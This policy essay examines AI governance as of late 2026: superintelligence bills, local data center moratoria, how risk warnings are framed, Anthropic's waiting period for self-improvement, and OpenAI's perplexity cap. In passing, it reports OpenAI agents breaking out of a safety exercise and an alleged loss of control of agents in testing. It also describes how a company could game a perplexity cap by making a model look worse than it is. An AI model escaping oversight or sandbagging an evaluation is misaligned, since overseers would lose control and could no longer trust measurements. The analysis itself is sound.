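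- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Two members of the House, one from each party, introduced it on September 3, the day of Sanders' announcement. The guidelines would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is only a discussion draft. Its provisions on frontier AI include definitions for safety incidents and for independent organizations that would verify companies' work, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.
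- The AI Threat Prevention Act is a proposal that the Future of Life Institute published on December 4. It would require independent safety tests before companies used or deployed certain systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in Britain also have a bill to ban superintelligence. On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, some technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

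S.5493 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it, which would give them a chance to define recursive self-improvement and decide which of the six traits they still want to ban.

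## Data center moratoria and what drives them

Congress has not banned any kind of AI, but hundreds of American towns and counties have stopped companies from building data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. These moratoria apply regardless of what the models can do. Most of the evidence points to more ordinary causes than warnings about AI, though the moratoria could also be a response to those warnings by people who have no way to stop the models themselves.

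### How much construction has stopped

Data Center Watch, run by the research firm 10a Labs, counts data center projects that local opposition has disrupted. Its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* classifies a project as blocked if local authorities refused a permit or the developer withdrew because of opposition, and as delayed if it is behind its original schedule but the developer is still seeking approval.

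By these definitions, opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). They disrupted at least 75 more, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the number fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter.

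The totals overstate how much investment the country has lost. Of the $18 billion in projects that opponents had blocked by March 2025, $14 billion was a single project in Arizona. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby that August, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch also warns that several factors often delay a project at once, including power shortages.

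Counts of local moratoria vary even more, presumably because the counters disagree about what qualifies. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counts more than 300 by the end of June, mostly from 2026. The Bipartisan Policy Center found only 54 in late July, according to S&P Global. In October, Scripps News reported nearly 500 in *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Most of the local measures are pauses while officials write standards (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

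Between January 1 and November 4, 2026, voters decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers, and 46 of the results favored tighter controls, according to a Ballotpedia count in Greenwood (2026), *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

Maine almost became the first state with a data center moratorium. In April 2026, its legislature passed a bill to ban data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. (One megawatt can supply several hundred homes.) Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, and its supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Maine Morning Star's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026) reports that Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" but objected that this one made no exception for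 a popular project in the town of Jay.

New York went first instead. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while officials write rules (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026)). The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a 20-megawatt threshold. Texas also halted new grid connections for data centers pending an audit, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*.

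### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The strongest link between AI warnings and data centers is a federal bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country until Congress passes a set of other laws. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* lists what those laws would have to do:

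- require federal review of AI products before release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers;
- share the wealth of AI companies with the public;
- require union labor on data center construction;
- let communities approve or reject local projects;
- prevent higher electric bills and environmental harm;
- make companies report various data.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar safeguards.

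*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) cites the 2023 pause letter and a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in addition to the warnings by Musk and Amodei in the bill's summary. The bill would impose a pause without waiting for others, but Hassabis had said he would support one if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei had set a similar condition about other countries.

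The moratorium's ending condition would be very hard to meet. If Congress had an even chance of passing each of the seven requirements, and the chances were independent, it would pass all seven less than 1% of the time (0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008). In practice, passing one would make passing the others more likely, and a later Congress could repeal the moratorium. Still, a legislator who cared only about AI safety would have to wait for agreement on union labor before construction could resume.

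Two Democratic senators attacked the bill. Mark Warner called it "idiocy", and John Fetterman said it would put China first. Reason also quotes Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, who objects that the bill would take decisions about local infrastructure away from states and towns. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) said the bill was widely considered unlikely to advance.

### The reasons opponents give

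In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant there, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

Fear of disaster can't explain this gap. Respondents in Slovic's early surveys rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale, whereas people don't expect a data center to expose them to radiation. People can oppose a building because it is ugly, loud or expensive for them, even if they don't think it is dangerous.

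In a separate survey in April, Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills. Worries about AI itself accounted for most of the remaining answers.

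Opposition to a local data center also varied much more with concern about the environment than with concern about energy supplies and prices. Among people worried about the environment, 78% were opposed, compared with 52% of those who were not worried. For energy, the figures were 73% and 65%.

*Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, gives more weight to jobs. It calls the fear of losing work to AI a primary anxiety behind the opposition, and notes that nearly two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. But people can hold this fear and oppose data centers for other reasons, and few of Gallup's respondents seem to have volunteered it. The article also says that complaints about water use have often been exaggerated, although those about electricity bills, tax breaks and noise are legitimate.

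People's stated reasons may not be their real ones. A resident who fears superintelligence may complain to the planning board about noise because the board can do something about noise. Gallup's respondents had less reason to do this, since they were answering a pollster rather than trying to persuade a board.

The timing also suggests that local concerns came first. Neighbors of a proposed data center in Fairfax County, Virginia, got officials to defer it indefinitely on November 16, 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and months before the public warnings of 2023. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a data center, after complaints about utility rates and the developer's credibility. When Mills vetoed Maine's bill, its sponsor complained about the veto's consequences for ratepayers, the grid and the environment, according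 to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*.

### Whether the opposition helped the warnings spread

The influence may have run the other way. In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 with the reactions to earlier resignations over safety. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million in its first two days.

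Lichtenberg's explanation is that Coxon's audience was already angry about AI. Three organizations that track opinion found that a majority turned against data centers in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left. By September, governors of both parties were restricting construction, and politicians as different as Sanders and Ted Cruz responded to Coxon's warning within about two days.

Communities had adopted about 300 moratoria by the end of June, before Coxon's post, so the post can't have caused them. The timing is more consistent with the moratoria helping his post spread than with the usual account, in which warnings frighten people into demanding bans. But the evidence that they helped is weak. Between February and September, OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety exercise, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter about pacing development, and senior colleagues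 at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Any of these could also have increased his reach.

Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it and make it more plausible to others. A cascade can start almost by accident and can spread true claims as well as false ones. It could have made Coxon's post famous even without a fight over data centers, though Lichtenberg thinks a receptive audience makes a cascade easier to start.

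The rapid growth of AI may also have caused both the opposition and the warnings, since it led companies to build more data centers and gave AI researchers more powerful models to worry about. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether people who lived near a disputed project were more likely to share Coxon's post than similar people elsewhere. The post was widely read but may not have changed many minds, since the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in October as in February.

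### Why local governments act first

Local authorities decide most permits for data centers, but they have no say over what OpenAI trains or releases. Cambridge could use its municipal health powers to regulate recombinant DNA experiments because they took place inside the city. A town that opposes AI for any reason, whether lost jobs or extinction, has little option but to block data centers.

Local governments also act when states are slow to regulate. CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) reports that California cities and counties have passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans since June 2026, after state rules failed to keep up.

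Moratoria also seem to spread from one town to the next. In August 2026, Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium because developers had approached its neighbors, although nobody had proposed a data center in Harpersville itself. Superior, Wisconsin, acted after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes both as part of a wider trend. Each moratorium makes the surrounding towns more likely sites, which gives councils without rules a reason to pause too. A council gives up little by pausing if no developer has applied.

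Local resistance doesn't always work. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined planned projects individually and found about 21 gigawatts of capacity in areas with moratoria. Only 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, was likely to be late. Most of the other projects were on other sites, already had permits, or would not need them until the moratorium ended. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares the delayed capacity with the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. The delayed projects equal about 6% of that, though the estimate leaves out a state pause in Texas.

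### Making data centers pay their own costs

Most of the local complaints have narrower remedies than a moratorium. South Dakota passed two laws in 2026 that make large data centers cover infrastructure costs, according to Data Center Watch. A Pennsylvania bill would put data centers in their own class of electricity customers so that regulators could set their rates separately. It would also require data centers of 100 megawatts or more to pay $500,000 a year toward poorer households' energy bills, S&P Global (2026) reports.

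Suppose a utility spends $600 million on power lines for one data center and recovers the money over 20 years from a million other customers. Ignoring interest, each pays $600. If a special tariff charges the data center instead, the other customers pay nothing. But if the data center closes after five years, $450 million is still unpaid, and the other customers may owe $450 each unless the data center's owner was required to pay for the full 20 years.

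A tariff like this deals with the cost of grid upgrades. It doesn't stop electricity prices from rising if demand grows faster than supply, and noise and water use need separate limits. Tax breaks are simpler to fix. Mills signed a law excluding data centers from Maine's business tax incentives on the day she vetoed the moratorium, according to the Office of Governor Mills' *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. In Texas, a sales tax exemption for data centers could cost the state $3.3 billion, according to a figure from the research group Good Jobs First cited in Ruddock's (2026) *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. These remedies wouldn't satisfy people who object to AI itself.

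### Whether the moratoria are overbroad

Whether a moratorium is an overbroad response to local harms depends mainly on how long it lasts. Every moratorium stops some data centers that would be quiet and cover their own costs, even though there are rules that would allow them. But a town may need several months to write such rules, and it can't easily remove a data center once it is built, so a short pause to write the rules first is valuable. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, for example, is using its 18-month moratorium to develop land-use and environmental standards.

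Longer or broader moratoria are harder to defend. Independence County, Arkansas, has stopped data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply. That is far longer than it takes to write a zoning code, though it may be reasonable if the county has no water to spare. A Virginia proposal would apply to data centers as small as 1 megawatt, and a Wisconsin proposal would stop existing data centers from operating, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Mills's objection to the Maine bill was also about breadth, since the bill would have blocked a project that neighbors wanted. Brookings argues that legislators should write safeguards instead of bans, because slowing construction won't reduce the demand for computing.

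These moratoria are both too broad and too narrow as protection against catastrophic AI risk. They block data centers that would store medical records or stream films, but still let companies train dangerous models in existing data centers or in the next county.

Even the size limits miss the hazard. Suppose a chip, together with its cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example. A data center with 30,000 of them uses 45 megawatts, which is below New York's threshold. It could complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months:

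10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds ≈ 96 days

New York's moratorium would allow a company to build a data center that could train a model large enough to fall under the state's RAISE Act.

The best safety argument for stopping construction is that it is easy to enforce, since a large data center is hard to hide. A national moratorium like the one Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose would be harder to avoid than local ones, because developers could not escape it by moving to another county, and the export ban would make it harder to move abroad. It would limit growth in computing power, which could slow the most demanding training runs. But companies could still switch some of the computers in existing data centers from serving customers to training new models.

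## What the evidence implies for communicating AI risk

Blocking data centers is a crude way to limit dangerous AI, and some AI companies have begun to propose their own limits. But people disagree about whether the heads of these companies should warn the public, and some of the strongest complaints come from inside the industry.

### The dispute over executives' warnings

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called some of the conversation about AI "not necessarily responsible" and said that such ideas "do have consequences" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). A week earlier, a man who had written a manifesto about human extinction allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Lehane wants companies to explain how AI will help people and their families. Altman has called a rival's warnings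 "fear-based marketing", although he gives similar warnings himself.

David Sacks, who now co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, blames the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for fearmongering, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Hallas (2026) writes in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks has also suggested someone "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

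The evidence that warnings drive the backlash is thin. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into an Indianapolis councilman's house and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*. Angelo cites an NBC News poll in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, but those voters had also heard about electricity bills and dangers to children. Lehane's remedy also has a poor record. Monsanto's reassuring 1998 advertisements did not stop five European governments from blocking new GM crops in 1999.

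Other critics say the warnings benefit the companies. ABC News notes that Anthropic and OpenAI needed new capital before listing on the stock market, and The New Republic says that predictions of doom may be perfect for funding rounds. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers, such as militaries using AI to kill people. Anthropic replies that it has called for regulation for years, and OpenAI says it recently paused training of its most advanced models.

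Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated are promoting many of the attacks on people who warn about it. He accepts that the well-funded groups giving the warnings deserve skepticism too. But a warning can be true even if someone profits from it. For example, CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and DuPont expected to earn more from their substitutes.

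Defenders of the warnings say the public bears the risk and has a right to know about it. They also argue that a hidden risk does more damage to trust once it comes out, as British ministers learned from mad cow disease. AI companies may not be able to hide much anyway. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of AI agents at least 80 times in testing, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Still, reassurance does not always backfire. French officials played down the fallout from Chernobyl, and France kept its reactors. Candor is easier to defend as a duty than as a way to avoid regulation.

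It is fairer to judge a warning by whether it helps lawmakers fit the law to the danger than by whether a ban follows, since some people would consider a ban a success. No experiment has compared how different warnings affect support for bans and for targeted rules, so most of the evidence comes from a dozen historical cases.

### Naming the hazardous activity

The best-supported practice is to say exactly which activity is dangerous. Cambridge's rules on DNA experiments and the first American ban on CFCs both closely matched the activities scientists had warned about.

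Moderate evidence suggests that a precise warning narrows a law that legislators already intend to pass, but there is little sign that it stops them from passing one. The main case against precise warnings is San Francisco, which banned official use of facial recognition despite Microsoft's detailed proposals. Naming the wrong thing can also do lasting damage. Europe's 1990 law on GM organisms named a technique, and it later covered gene-edited plants.

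Many AI warnings are imprecise, and people who agree with them may want very different laws. A warning that no model should train its successor without human approval leaves legislators much less to guess about.

### Attaching a rule and a condition for lifting it

A developer who asks for a restriction can also say what should end it. The biologists' 1974 pause had such a condition, and guidelines replaced it the next year. The European halt on GM crops also had a condition, and import approvals resumed once the EU had met it, which took almost five years.

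A condition for lifting a restriction can also keep the restriction in place. California's utilities could not make the federal government find a site for nuclear waste, and Kenyan officials could always say that the evidence on GM food was not yet sufficient. The cases give fair support for conditions that someone can meet and someone else can check, but almost none for vague ones like "until it is safe".

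Listeners may also drop the conditions a developer places on support for a policy, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez did when they cited Demis Hassabis's support for a pause. A developer who cares about a condition should probably put it in proposed legal text, where it is harder to leave out than in an interview.

### Letting outsiders verify

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and want independent safety standards, so a company's own assurances are unlikely to satisfy them. Outside checks also make narrower laws more workable. Britain could allow research cloning because inspectors already visited the laboratories. Across the twelve cases, the best predictor of the outcome was whether the deciding body could administer a narrower rule.

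Biogen had accepted inspections in Cambridge before its 1982 spill, and the city still let the company expand afterward. That is encouraging, but Cambridge also wanted the tax revenue.

The European halt on GM crops is the strongest evidence against relying on outside verification. Governments blocked crops that the EU's own scientific committees had supported, because many opponents cared about choice or corporate power. The evidence therefore gives moderate support to outside verification where people are worried about safety, and little where they object to something else.

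AI companies have started to let outsiders evaluate them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have roughly the same access as an employee, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged similar steps across the industry. By contrast, Microsoft promised in January 2026 to protect communities near its data centers from higher electric bills, but The New Republic points out that no independent party checks whether it does.

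### Telling investors and legislators the same thing

The New Republic contrasts what OpenAI says with what it lobbies for. In April 2026, the company published proposals for sharing the gains from AI with the public. Its president, Greg Brockman, had given millions to a political group that opposes state AI regulation, and OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for large-scale harm. Anthropic opposed the bill.

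A company that warns about a danger and then asks for protection from lawsuits gives people a reason to doubt one of the two messages. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks has told AI companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. Sacks would rely on product liability instead of a system of approvals, while Amodei wants both. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that complying with a new AI law should not protect companies from liability, and that states should usually be free to pass stricter laws.

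Supporting a law that costs the company money can make its warning more believable. In the earlier example, a warning raised the suspicious listener's estimate of the danger only to 24%. Suppose the developer then supports a costly law, and she thinks it would do so 30% of the time if the technology were dangerous but only 3% of the time if it were safe. Her estimate rises to about 76%:

(0.24 × 0.3) / (0.24 × 0.3 + 0.76 × 0.03) ≈ 0.76

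The effect mostly disappears if she suspects that the law would hurt smaller competitors more.

No one has shown that consistent messaging from developers changes laws, and the historical support for it is weak. In the closest case, Somerville, the Genetics Institute's reassurance conflicted with earlier warnings, but those warnings came from other scientists, not the company. Monsanto lobbied Washington for stricter rules while telling the public its crops were safe, and no American ban followed. Consistency is still worth having for the sake of trust.

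### Involving affected communities early

Harvard's neighbors learned about its planned DNA research from a newspaper and fought it. But the citizens who later heard both sides recommended letting the research continue. In Alameda, the council stopped a cloud-brightening study that had taken it by surprise.

Early involvement can also end a project sooner. Harvard's planned balloon test in Sweden never took place after the Sámi objected, and Austria never used a finished reactor because its voters rejected it. In the Innsbruck experiment, reading that residents would help choose sites for mobile phone masts lowered people's trust in the health protections.

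The evidence that consulting local communities helps companies avoid restrictions is mixed. The evidence is stronger that it helps them learn what people object to while they can still change their plans. Consultation is also easiest for data centers, which have neighbors. A model used worldwide has no obvious local community to consult.

### Amodei's waiting period

In late November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each tried to turn their warnings into limits that others could measure. Anthropic's Amodei wants to slow AI development, but he still calls stopping or pausing it "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks AI can be safe and bring great benefits, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

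His outline for a law would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, let the government or licensed outsiders test it, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could use a defined procedure to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even one used only inside the company. Lifland (2026), who quotes much of the outline in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgment calls.

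The most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to filter data or make chips run more efficiently, and that the danger lies at the other extreme, where a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A regulator could extend the period.

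Suppose a company normally needs 180 days to develop its next model, and using its newest model makes this work 50% faster than the previous one did. If the company has to wait 75 days before using the newest model, it does only 50 days' worth of work in that time. It then needs another 130 days, so the next model arrives after 205 days instead of 180.

This proposal does well on the first two practices because it names an activity and has an end date. It would also let researchers keep using AI tools, which the superintelligence bill's ban on "precursor" traits might not. Its weak point is the phrase "significantly greater capabilities", which someone would have to define. A company could release many small improvements and say that none was significant.

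Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and he stresses that they are very uncertain. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept this up, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work.

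Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, mainly because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Outsiders could make the estimate only because Anthropic had said what it was delaying and for how long.

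Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". A precise proposal shows where people disagree about the size of the danger, though it doesn't settle the disagreement.

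### Capping AI by perplexity

OpenAI's proposal uses a measure called perplexity. A language model reads a text and estimates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. If it gives the correct piece a probability of one in four each time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they call loss:

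loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct piece)

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. He acknowledges that the scores help competitors see where OpenAI stands.

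According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI measures its models on internal computer code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki puts the next important range at 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 and would be about 2.0 in Pachocki's range. A small numerical change therefore separates an early chatbot from a system that does original mathematics.

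Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit.

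The proposal's first threshold is meant to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but nobody has specified the test. The Asilomar scientists were further along when they met, since their scheme specified which precautions a laboratory needed for each kind of experiment.

It is also hard to know where a limit should go. Weitzman's argument for hard limits depends on harm rising steeply past some point, and there may well be such a point for AI. But in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

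### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 by publishing the company's scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. He also offers to collaborate on shared measures.

Kaplan's main objection to the cap is that it covers only pretraining. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan uses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the later o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining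 would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

OpenAI's figures support him. Mowshowitz points out that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, they could still have built nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025.

Kaplan also objects that each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the scores. This seems easier to fix. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test.

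Cheating is harder to prevent. Under a cap, a company would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every Z in the test, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes under any cap. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is cheating.

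Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the cap was in force. If a company then broke the agreement, or the cap was lifted, it could use all of those methods at once and catch up quickly. Competitors might also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still favor the cap, as long as a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would gain time and could lead to better rules.

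Kaplan's suggestions include embedded evaluators and independent testers, and he thinks scrutiny by regulators might deter cheating. OpenAI says it will develop voluntary standards "with or without government support" and wants them to cover when development should slow or stop. Companies can probably agree on a voluntary standard faster than Congress can pass a law, but without outside enforcement it would bind only the companies that chose to follow it.

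### Where the historical comparison weakens

All of this assumes that earlier technologies are a reasonable guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, many of them about weapons and treaties. It lists the usual objections to the analogy: AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect; private companies do much of the research; experts disagree about the risks; and the technology is changing quickly in ways that are hard to predict.

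She replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one account because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Amodei may face a similar problem, because he asks for cooperation with China on safety while insisting on export controls and on keeping authoritarian states from building AI first.

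Because AI has so many uses, the lessons from earlier technologies about overly broad warnings and bans matter more, but the lessons about public support are less reliable. A country that gives up nuclear reactors can get electricity elsewhere, and European shoppers hardly noticed the absence of GM soy. More than a billion people already use AI for all kinds of work, so a broad ban would stop more harmless activity and would probably meet more resistance. A warning about "AI" or a ban on "AI" is far too broad to be useful.

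The lessons about inspection and repeal are weaker for AI because it spreads as software. Inspectors could visit a laboratory in Cambridge, and Austria could leave its reactor switched off. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. This strengthens the case for acting before release and for monitoring the hardware. Several of the works Hatz reviews propose controlling advanced chips the way governments control nuclear material.

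The speed of AI progress may matter most. The EU took eight years to change its rules for gene-edited plants, and the plants changed little meanwhile. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A threshold that separates dangerous models from ordinary ones today could cover a cheap chatbot in two years, or miss a more dangerous model trained in a new way. A developer who proposes a limit on AI should therefore also propose a date to review it, within months rather than years.
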